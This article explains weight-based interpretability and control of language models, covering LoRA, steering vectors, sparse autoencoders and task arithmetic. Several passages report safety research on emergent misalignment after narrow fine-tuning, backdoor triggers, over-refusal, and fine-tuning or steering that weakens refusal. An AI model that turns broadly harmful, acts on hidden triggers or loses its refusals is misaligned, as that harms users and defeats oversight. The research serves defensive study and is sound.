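# Weight-based interventions on language models for interpretability and control

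## What a model's weights are and what it means to intervene on them

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine this computation. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A running model also produces temporary vectors called activations. The model computes them from its weights and the text it is processing, so they differ from one text to the next.

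Weight-based interventions deliberately change a model's weights, either to learn how the model produces some behaviour or to make it behave differently. These behaviours are mostly relevant to safety, such as refusing dangerous requests or deceiving users. A model's weights, listed in order, form one long vector, which is a point in parameter space (also called weight space), where each weight has its own dimension. Training moves this point in many small steps, while an edit moves it in a direction that someone has chosen.

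### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. From there on every token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which has a few hundred dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The model consists of a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a part called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each part computes an update from the stream and adds it back. If $h$ is the stream as it enters a layer, then

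$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes layers as "reading" from the residual stream and "writing" to it. Reading means multiplying the stream by a matrix, and writing means adding the layer's output to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, and whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it.

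The MLP works on each token position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give its standard form as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. The model takes the inner product of that row with the stream, adds a constant (the bias, which is also a weight), and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies the neuron's column of $W_2$ by the result and adds the product to the stream. Each neuron therefore has a direction it reads, a threshold, and a direction it writes. Many recent models use a gated MLP, which has an extra reading matrix but writes to the stream in the same way, so *Weight Patching* (2026) treats each neuron in such a model as a unit that adds multiples of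 one fixed vector to the stream.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose inner products determine how strongly one position draws on each earlier one. The value matrix reads from the stream at those earlier positions, and the output matrix writes the weighted mixture into the stream at the current position. Separate weights therefore determine where a head takes information from and what information it takes. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

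After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these steps as $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$, where LN is the rescaling and $h_L$ is the final stream. A model with no layers could still predict the next token from the current one, because the embedding and unembedding matrices can store that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could not use any earlier tokens.

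The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model has different weights but behaves the same. Much of the work on weights therefore studies directions instead of single coordinates. MLP neurons are an exception, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

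### Read directions, write directions and singular vectors

The simplest matrix that does anything has one read direction and one write direction. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 6 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ maps the input $(1,0)$ to $(3,6)$, $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$, and $(1,1)$ to $(4,8)$. The matrix has rank one because all its outputs are multiples of a single vector, $(1,2)$, which is the write direction. The multiple is the inner product of the input with $(3,1)$, the read direction, so an input perpendicular to the read direction, such as $(1,-3)$, gives zero.

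Every other matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, for instance

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One piece reads the sum of the two input coordinates and writes to the second output coordinate. The other reads their difference and writes to the first. Here the two read directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the two write directions. A decomposition with that property exists for every matrix, and it is called the singular value decomposition:

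$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The $v_i$ are the read directions and the $u_i$ are the write directions. Both are called singular vectors, and each has length one. The singular values $\sigma_i$ (unrelated to the function $\sigma$ above) give the strength of each piece in descending order, and in this example they are about 2.83 and 1.41. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. Keeping only the $k$ strongest pieces gives the closest possible rank-$k$ approximation of the matrix.

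Strength in this sense depends only on the matrix, so even the strongest piece contributes little to what the model does if activations rarely point along its read direction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses parameter decomposition, which also splits matrices into rank-one pieces but chooses them by their effect on the model's output.

### Fine-tuning, weight differences and LoRA

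Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The weight difference is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it, usually written $\Delta W$ for a single matrix. It contains everything the training changed, but nobody can read it directly. In ordinary fine-tuning, the full weight difference has as many entries as the model has weights.

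Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and learns only an addition to it,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

in which $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, with $r$ far smaller than the size of $W_0$. Each row of $A$ is a read direction, and the matching column of $B$ is its write direction. With $r = 1$ the addition is a rank-one matrix like the one above, only larger. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, that means 24,576 trainable numbers in place of about 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model, and afterwards one can add $BA$ into the weights for good or subtract it again.

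Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried, often with a rank of only one or two. This supports their hypothesis that a low-rank change to the weights is enough to adapt a model, but it doesn't show that full fine-tuning makes a low-rank change. LoRA can only produce low-rank weight differences, so when a study finds simple structure in one, that structure may come from the method.

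### Gradient and curvature

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model this is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, has one entry per weight, and each entry records how fast the loss changes when that weight increases slightly. Training repeatedly takes a small step against it:

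$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of all weights and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

At the end of successful training the gradient is close to zero, since no small step helps much any more. Directions in weight space still differ greatly in how much harm a larger step does, and curvature measures this. For a step of size $\varepsilon$ along a direction $d$ of length one,

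$$L(\theta + \varepsilon d) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, d^{\top} H d.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $d^{\top}Hd$ is the curvature along $d$. If the curvature is large, a modest change to the weights along $d$ ruins the predictions, but if it is near zero, even a large change barely affects the loss. Someone editing the weights would like to find directions that strongly affect one behaviour and have little curvature for everything else.

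### Steering, refusal and emergent misalignment

Activation steering is an alternative to editing weights. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream $h$ while the model runs, so that $h \leftarrow h + m v$, where $m$ sets the strength. A common method, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, averages the activations on each of two contrasting groups of examples and uses the difference between the averages as $v$. The model returns to its old behaviour as soon as the additions stop.

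Studies of both kinds of intervention most often use refusal as a test case. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a typical refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale. Developers train models to refuse by fine-tuning them on harmful queries paired with refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models also learn to react to harmless wording that happens to accompany the harmful queries, and then reject ordinary requests, which is called over-refusal. An intervention on refusal can fail by making the model refuse too much or too little, and a successful intervention does not show that it targets the whole mechanism. For example, steering along a single direction can switch refusal on or off, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the model may also represent refusal.

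Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) give the strictest definition, which requires that the increase in misbehaviour come from the fine-tuning, arise on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and not be a mere loss of ability. Under this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice is not emergently misaligned if it just gives more bad medical advice.

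Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, compared the two versions of each, and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They report a correlation of 0.67 between size and susceptibility. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with 13 datasets and saw no clear relation to size. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so they could not have observed what happens above 200 billion. But the biggest shift in their study was in a 14-billion-parameter model, which rules out a general size threshold, unless that model's loss of nearly seven percentage points on ability tests accounts for its score. The choice of training data probably explains much of the disagreement, since insecure code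 was among the weaker of the 13 datasets at producing misalignment. The effect is especially interesting for research on weights because a rank-one LoRA addition is enough to produce it, which shows that a very small change to the weights can alter a model's behavior very broadly.

Nadaf tested whether misalignment lies along flat directions of the loss, which would explain why it arises so easily. The test used eight weight-space directions taken from the weight differences of misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. None of the directions was flat, and their summed curvature was about seven times that of eight random directions. This result comes from a single model and still needs to be tested on others.

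### Locating, editing and monitoring

Work on weights involves three tasks. Locating a behaviour means finding which weights produce it, whether those are whole layers, single attention heads or neurons, or directions that run across many of them. Editing means changing those weights to weaken, strengthen or remove the behaviour. Monitoring means inspecting a model's weights for signs of problems without changing them, usually by looking at the weight difference from a training run. Fierro and Roger, whose work Schreiber and Goldstein discuss, detected emergent misalignment during training by comparing the direction of a model's weight updates with a known misalignment direction. They did this without asking the model any questions, though so far only in models of about seven billion parameters.

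Being able to explain a mechanism does not guarantee being able to control it. Barez and colleagues list moving from explanation to robust control among the field's open problems, and Nadaf gives an example. He found a set of directions in the residual stream linked to reckless personas. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the removal. Finding directions that mattered in the activations did not give him a usable way to intervene on the weights.

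### Four tests of an intervention

The plainest test is the size of the effect: how much more or less often the behaviour occurs. The answer depends heavily on the questions put to the model. Betley and colleagues counted 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Starting rates matter too, because a behaviour that is already frequent has little room to grow. Domingues and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rise by the room that was left,

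$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

so that a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. They also show how much a single overall rate can hide. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one specific behaviour, most often deception.

Side effects are changes to behaviour that the intervention was not meant to touch. Researchers look for them with ability benchmarks, with ratings of whether answers are coherent, and with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original model's next-token probabilities $P$ with the edited model's $Q$ on harmless text:

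$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the original model is evenly split between two tokens and the edited one favours the first by 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.51. Some side effect of this kind seems hard to avoid. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors at varying strengths to two models of seven and nine billion parameters. With all three methods, the pull towards the target concept grew and then levelled off, while the models' ability to give a coherent, relevant answer peaked near zero strength and declined from there. An effect size therefore means little unless the strength and the damage are reported with it. Nadaf's intervention succeeded, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow task it was being trained on.

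An intervention should also generalise to inputs unlike those used to build it. Steering vectors often fail to do so. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a vector can work on some inputs, while on others its effect fails, weakens or even reverses. Such failures are easy to miss. For example, Domingues and colleagues note that some remedies for emergent misalignment yield models that pass the standard questions but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the original training context.

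The last test is whether an edit survives further training. Companies routinely fine-tune the models they use, and anyone who downloads a model with open weights can do the same. A weight edit has to withstand this better than ordinary safety training does. A small amount of fine-tuning data can weaken a safety-trained model's refusal, even when the data are benign and the method is LoRA. One study cited by Schreiber and Goldstein found that benign fine-tuning raised harmful responses by an average of 6.51% in standard dense models. To test an edit, researchers usually fine-tune the edited model on unrelated data or on data chosen to bring the behaviour back, and measure how much training it takes for the behaviour to return. A quick return suggests that the edit suppressed the behaviour but left the means of producing it in place.

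## The case for weights over activations, and how the two are related

Most interpretability research studies activations instead of weights. One reason is size, since a model has far more weights than it has activations at any one token position. Another is that activations change with the input, so a researcher can look for the ones that appear on a particular kind of text. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy the activations of one layer while using few of its own units at a time. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

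$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + c), \qquad \hat h = Dz,$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training pushes $\hat h$ towards $h$ and keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $D$ is its direction in activation space. Researchers label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Critics of training autoencoders on activations point out that such an autoencoder receives only the vectors at one layer and has no information about how later layers use them. Its latents may therefore describe the activations well but differ from the quantities the model computes with. Critics describe this as finding features of the activations rather than features of the model. The main argument for also using the weights is that they determine what later layers read from the activations.

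### How activations can mislead

Some structure in activations comes from the data. For example, a model might take two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and use each separately, while every point $(x, y)$ in its data lies on a spiral. The spiral will show up in the activations, and a researcher may conclude that the model represents it, even though the model's computation doesn't depend on it. Text contains far more structure than this, and some of it will show up in any network's activations.

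In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and the score measured how well it could use that explanation to tell where the latent was active. In the larger models, random copies scored about as well as trained ones. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred scored near chance. However, latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A good score therefore shows that a latent is easy to describe, but not that the model learned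 it.

Some evidence, however, suggests that autoencoders capture something that comes from training. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared autoencoder features across models and found little similarity between the features of trained models and those of random ones. This result can't show whether later layers use what the autoencoders capture.

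Even when the model uses a structure in its activations, an autoencoder may divide that structure differently than the model does. Suppose some activations lie along a curve, and an autoencoder with 500 latents cuts the curve into 500 short pieces. Later layers may read only 100 directions, close together where small differences affect the prediction and far apart elsewhere. A researcher can't tell from the activations which division the model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. With about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Either the model has many more than 131,000 features and each run found a different selection, or much of the division is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose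 treat an autoencoder's features as a useful way to split up activation space, but warn against reading them as a list of the features the model truly uses.

Training an autoencoder to use few active latents can also merge features that the model keeps separate. For example, a model might represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles by adding a colour vector to a shape vector, with later layers reading colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents can assign one to each combination, so that one latent is active at a time, or assign two to colour and two to shape, so that two are active. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, the penalty instead favours separate features, because they need only six active latents while the combinations need nine. In both cases, the penalty does not depend on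 how later layers use the vectors.

The last difficulty is that a layer often needs several neurons to compute one quantity. For example, two neurons might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which the next matrix adds to get $|x|$. Only the direction $(1,1)$ in activation space then affects later layers. But if $x$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the direction $(1,-1)$ has four times the variance, so principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, puts it first. That direction encodes $x$, which the later layers never receive. A layer that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons has one useful direction and nine by-products. In a real layer, thousands of such calculations may share neurons, and the by-products can look meaningful because they vary with the same inputs. In the two-neuron case, the useful direction can be read directly from the next weight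 matrix, but it is much harder to find when many calculations overlap.

### Replies to the argument

Researchers can test a feature by intervening on it. If removing the feature from the activations changes nothing in the output, the model wasn't using it. This works well for checking a feature someone has already found, but less well for distinguishing the model's own feature from a similar one, because adding any vector that overlaps with the right direction will have some of the right effect. The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the best one for writing it. If an activation is $f_1(1,0) + f_2(1,1)$, adding $(1,0)$ raises $f_1$ alone, but measuring $f_1$ without interference from $f_2$ requires taking the inner product with $(1,-1)$. Weight matrices have separate read and write directions, a difference that an activation vector alone doesn't reveal.

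Another reply is that autoencoders may divide things differently from the model, but that this is not a serious fault. Someone who can tell when a model represents a red square or a red circle can work out when it represents red. Critics answer that the same defence would cover raw neurons, which describe the activations exactly but are still hard to understand. The defenders still have a point, because much of an autoencoder's value lies in labels that people can understand. But their reply works better for monitoring than for editing. If the model uses colour and shape separately, deleting the "red square" direction will also damage its handling of red circles and blue squares.

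Defenders also note that the argument applies to single layers studied in isolation. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, and methods that use gradients both take in more of the computation, but they don't remove every problem. If a layer only rotates the plane, the spiral remains in its output, and a transcoder may describe it both before and after the layer. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives evidence that the extra information helps. Its method favours latents with sparse connections through a layer, meaning that each output latent depends on few input latents. These connections were much sparser in trained networks than in random ones, and the improvement over ordinary autoencoders was also larger in trained networks. The scores in Heap and colleagues' study mostly did not show this kind of contrast.

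The most important objection to focusing on weights is that they have no safety-relevant meaning until someone connects them to inputs. Suppose a small network approves a request whenever its first input exceeds its second. A researcher could read this rule exactly from the weights and still not know whether the network is dangerous, because that depends on what the two inputs measure. It is also hard to tell from the weights whether a model ignores something it should consider.

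The critics' examples show that activations from one layer can be insufficient, but the critics don't claim to have proved that activation-based work must fail. How often this matters in large models is an empirical question. The objection about inputs doesn't rule out studying weights either, provided that researchers study them on relevant data. In practice most methods use both weights and activations, and simple algebra shows how closely the two are related.

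### Steering as a change of bias

Let one linear part of a model compute $y = Wx + b$, where $x$ is its input, $W$ its weight matrix and $b$ its bias. Fine-tuning replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$ and $b$ with $b + \Delta b$, so the output changes by $\Delta W x + \Delta b$. Steering adds $mv$ to the output, which is the same as adding $mv$ to the bias. Xu and colleagues put both into a single formula,

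$$y = (W + m_1 \Delta W)\,x + (b + m_2 \Delta b),$$

in which $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of each change. The methods differ in which terms they use and in how many numbers they have to learn. The last column gives that count for a square matrix of width 4,096.

| Method | Change in the output | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one matrix and its bias | $m(\Delta W x + \Delta b)$ | 16,781,312 |
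| LoRA of rank 8 | $m\,BAx$ | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | $m\,\Delta b$ | 4,096 |

A small example shows what the difference amounts to. Take a rank-one edit with read direction $(1,0)$ and write direction $(0,2)$:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(3,1)$, the inner product with the read direction is 3, so the edit adds $(0,6)$. For $(0,1)$, it is 0, so the edit adds nothing. Steering by $(0,2)$ adds $(0,2)$ in both cases. If the two inputs are equally common, the best fixed replacement for the edit is its average, $(0,3)$, which is too small for the first input and too large for the second. A single steering vector can reproduce the edit exactly only on inputs with the same component along the read direction, such as $(1,1)$ and $(1,5)$.

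Removing a direction is a case where the two approaches agree on every input. Let $r$ be a vector of length one. Subtracting from $Wx$ its component along $r$ gives

$$(I - rr^{\top})(Wx) = \big((I - rr^{\top})W\big)x,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The left side edits the activation each time the model runs, and the right side edits the matrix once. With $r = (0,1)$, for example, the edit sets the bottom row of a two-row matrix to zero. If the layer has a bias, it needs the same treatment. To keep $r$ out of the whole residual stream, one has to edit the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream, because any of them could put the direction back.

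### How close the two come in practice

A weight edit acts like a steering vector when it adds nearly the same thing to every input. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this in Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses the implications of its fine-tuning data to answer different kinds of questions. In one task, the model learns distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and later has to name the real city behind the label. They trained a LoRA on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors lay along the same line, although the LoRA had rank 64 and could have added vectors in many directions.

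This doesn't make the LoRA a constant, because the vectors could still differ in length or sign. Wang and colleagues extracted an average vector and added it unconditionally. In early layers this produced the behaviour, but less reliably than the LoRA and with worse generalisation. Steering vectors that they trained directly did as well as the LoRA or better on the tasks where the method worked at all. The obvious candidate for such a vector is the activations for the real city minus those for its code name, but the trained vectors had little similarity to it, and different training runs gave quite different vectors. A vector that produces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how the model normally represents it.

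To compare the methods, Xu and colleagues used two measures. For each prompt they took one answer that expresses the target concept, $A_p$, and one that expresses its opposite, $A_n$. Preference and utility are then

$$\log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, preference is about 0.69 and utility about $-3.48$. Preference at first rose roughly in proportion to intervention strength, then levelled off while utility fell. To explain this, Xu and colleagues propose that normal activations occupy a limited region, and that strong interventions push them out of it, where later layers can no longer process them properly. Curves based on this idea fit most of their data with $R^2$ above 0.95. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, so a close fit to a smooth line is weak evidence for the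 explanation. The utility measure is also crude, because it falls when a model gives a good answer in different words.

Xu and colleagues compared interventions on a test of psychopathic tendencies, where the unmodified Gemma model scored 50%. A steering vector made by averaging activations reached only 53%, while vectors trained for the purpose reached 97% to 99%. LoRA, which changes weight matrices, reached 99% to 100%. For this kind of control, how they obtained the vector mattered much more than whether the intervention was a vector or a matrix. They mostly tested attributes such as personality and style, and acknowledge that their results may not carry over to complex reasoning or safety-critical content.

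Steering vectors don't always match fine-tuning on harder tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning. The vectors produced gains similar to full fine-tuning for most model-dataset pairs, and where they fell short, LoRA usually made up the difference. This fits the view that a fixed vector can strengthen abilities a model already has, but that some improvements need a change that depends on the input.

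Prompts provide a more direct test of that limit, since a prompt also changes how a model treats everything after it. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, start from a result that a weight change can reproduce the effect of an instruction exactly, one token at a time. If the attention output is $a$ without the instruction and $a + \delta$ with it, the required change to the next matrix is

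$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad\text{since}\qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta).$$

Each token needs its own rank-one edit. To make a single permanent edit, Mazzawi and colleagues replaced these with one vector, the average of the $\delta$s, and one matrix fitted by least squares. On Gemma 3 1B this worked perfectly for adding or multiplying numbers. Compared with using the real instruction, accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 92.7% for translating French words, but from 79.0% to 47.6% for naming a country's capital. Because the permanent edit includes a matrix, its effect can still depend on the input, but one matrix can't reproduce all the separate edits.

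### Where the equivalence stops

The formula for a single linear part says nothing about what happens inside a nonlinear layer. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive how far the match extends for small changes. For an ordinary MLP without biases, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h)$, adding $\Delta h$ to the input changes the output by approximately

$$W_2 S\,W_1\Delta h,$$

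where $S$ is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of $\sigma$ at each neuron. Fine-tuning both matrices changes it by approximately

$$W_2 S\,\Delta W_1 h + \Delta W_2\,\sigma(W_1h).$$

The two first terms match if $W_1\Delta h = \Delta W_1h$, which generally requires a different $\Delta h$ for each input. Such a $\Delta h$ may not exist, because an MLP usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Steering before the MLP produces no counterpart to the remaining term, which comes from the change to $W_2$, so Adila and colleagues recommend intervening later, preferably on the residual stream after the whole layer, which also includes what attention has added. They obtain the same result for gated MLPs, with one more term of the first kind.

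Adila and colleagues mostly use "steering" to mean adding $W_b\,\phi(W_a h)$ to the stream at every layer, where $W_a$ and $W_b$ are small trained matrices and $\phi$ is an optional function. The addition therefore depends on the input, as a LoRA's does. This method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. It did better than LoRA on the two smallest models, but on Qwen 3 4B it ended 0.9 points below full fine-tuning, while LoRA ended 0.8 points above. Steering in the usual sense, with a single fixed vector per layer, fell short of full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average across the four models. The gap was much larger on some tasks. On ListOps, which requires evaluating long nested expressions, Qwen 3 4B scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning with fixed vectors and 3.1 points below with the input-dependent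 method.

Even input-dependent steering and fine-tuning can't always replace each other. Consider a layer that computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where $x$ is the stream and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is the MLP's contribution. Its slope is 1 for negative inputs and 2 for positive ones. Fine-tuning the MLP's output matrix gives $x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which leaves the slope for negative inputs at 1. Linear steering after the layer gives $\beta(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which keeps the slope for positive inputs at twice the slope for negative ones. A slope of 3 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones requires both. Adila and colleagues therefore trained a LoRA and a steering method together. To stop the two from learning the same thing, they used the projection from the previous example, with several directions instead of one. The combination beat each of its parts on mathematics problems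 with Gemma 3 1B, but a larger LoRA did clearly better on a commonsense task with Llama 3.2 1B.

Their derivation also covers only small changes. When two successive matrices both change, the output includes a term $\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1x$ that neither edit produces alone, and this term grows quickly with the size of the edits. Subtracting the original activations from the fine-tuned ones always gives a shift that matches the fine-tuned model exactly, but computing it requires running the fine-tuned model.

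Steering can also act at a single token position, while a change of bias applies at every position. Wang and colleagues steered at only the last token in an experiment on backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour. They added the same vector each time, yet the model made risky choices when the trigger was in the prompt and safe ones when it wasn't. When they restored the original query vectors in all layers, the backdoor stopped working, which suggests that the added vector had changed the last token's queries so that its attention heads responded to the trigger. The effect of adding a constant vector can therefore depend on the input once later layers have processed the vector.

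## Adding and subtracting the effects of fine-tuning

Anyone who has the weight difference from a fine-tuning run can add it to a model or subtract it. Ilharco and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name task arithmetic, and they called the weight difference for a task its task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\tau.$$

A strength of $\lambda = 1$ gives back the fine-tuned model, $0.5$ moves the weights half as far, $2$ moves them twice as far, and $-1$ moves them the same distance in the opposite direction. This needs no further training, but the models must have the same architecture and, in practice, the same starting weights, because each entry of the vector has to be added to a weight that has the same function in each model.

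Ilharco and colleagues found that adding the vectors for several tasks could improve one model on all of them. They also built vectors by analogy. If task A is to B as C is to D, then adding $\tau_C + \tau_B - \tau_A$ to a model can improve its performance on D without training on data from D.

Subtraction is the more interesting operation for safety because it could remove a behaviour using only examples of that behaviour, but it also affects other abilities. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with image models, subtracting a task vector at half strength cut accuracy on the target task by 22.0 percentage points. Accuracy also fell by 4.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points on ImageNet, two other image benchmarks, so testing on ImageNet alone would have missed most of the damage to other abilities.

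### Subtracting a harm vector

In an early safety application, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024, *Safety Arithmetic*) fine-tuned a chat model on harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a harm vector. They kept the largest 10% of its entries, set the rest to zero, and subtracted the resulting vector from the model they wanted to make safer.

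In a second step, Hazra and colleagues recorded the model's activations for about 30 harmful questions, once with a safe answer and once with a harmful one, and found the main direction in which the two differed. They added this direction at every layer while the model ran. The table shows how often five models gave unsafe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4. Llama 2 and Mistral are chat models, and the other three are fine-tuned for mathematics or code.

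| Unsafe answers (%) | Llama 2 | Mistral | WizardMath | LlamaMath | EvolCodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.8 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 56.7 | 92.2 |
| Whole harm vector subtracted | 21.7 | 63.1 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 59.8 |
| Largest 10% subtracted | 12.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 20.0 | 62.1 |
| Activation step only | 14.6 | 44.2 | 79.6 | 49.8 | 88.1 |
| Largest 10% and activation step | 6.2 | 24.2 | 37.7 | 15.6 | 51.5 |

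In the fine-tuned models, subtraction accounted for most of the effect, and the activation step achieved little by itself. In the chat models, subtracting the whole vector slightly raised the rate of unsafe answers in nine of ten cases across five sets of harmful questions, while subtracting the trimmed vector lowered it in all ten. Perhaps the many small entries carry changes that have little to do with harm. But Hazra and colleagues did not search for good settings, so the whole vector might also have worked at another strength.

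The full procedure lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 46.9% to 45.6% for Llama 2 and from 62.0% to 60.1% for Mistral. Keeping more of the harm vector lowered them further. Llama 2 refused 8.7% of harmless requests, down from 17.8%, so it didn't become safer by refusing everything. Results on one of the five test sets don't show generalisation, because Hazra and colleagues had trained the harm vector on all of its questions.

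### Why a single task vector removes too much

Some of the changes in a task vector are unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) encountered this problem in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that were high or low in each of the Big Five personality traits, which gave them ten vectors. Adding the low-openness vector lowered the model's openness score from 4.24 to 2.06 on a five-point scale.

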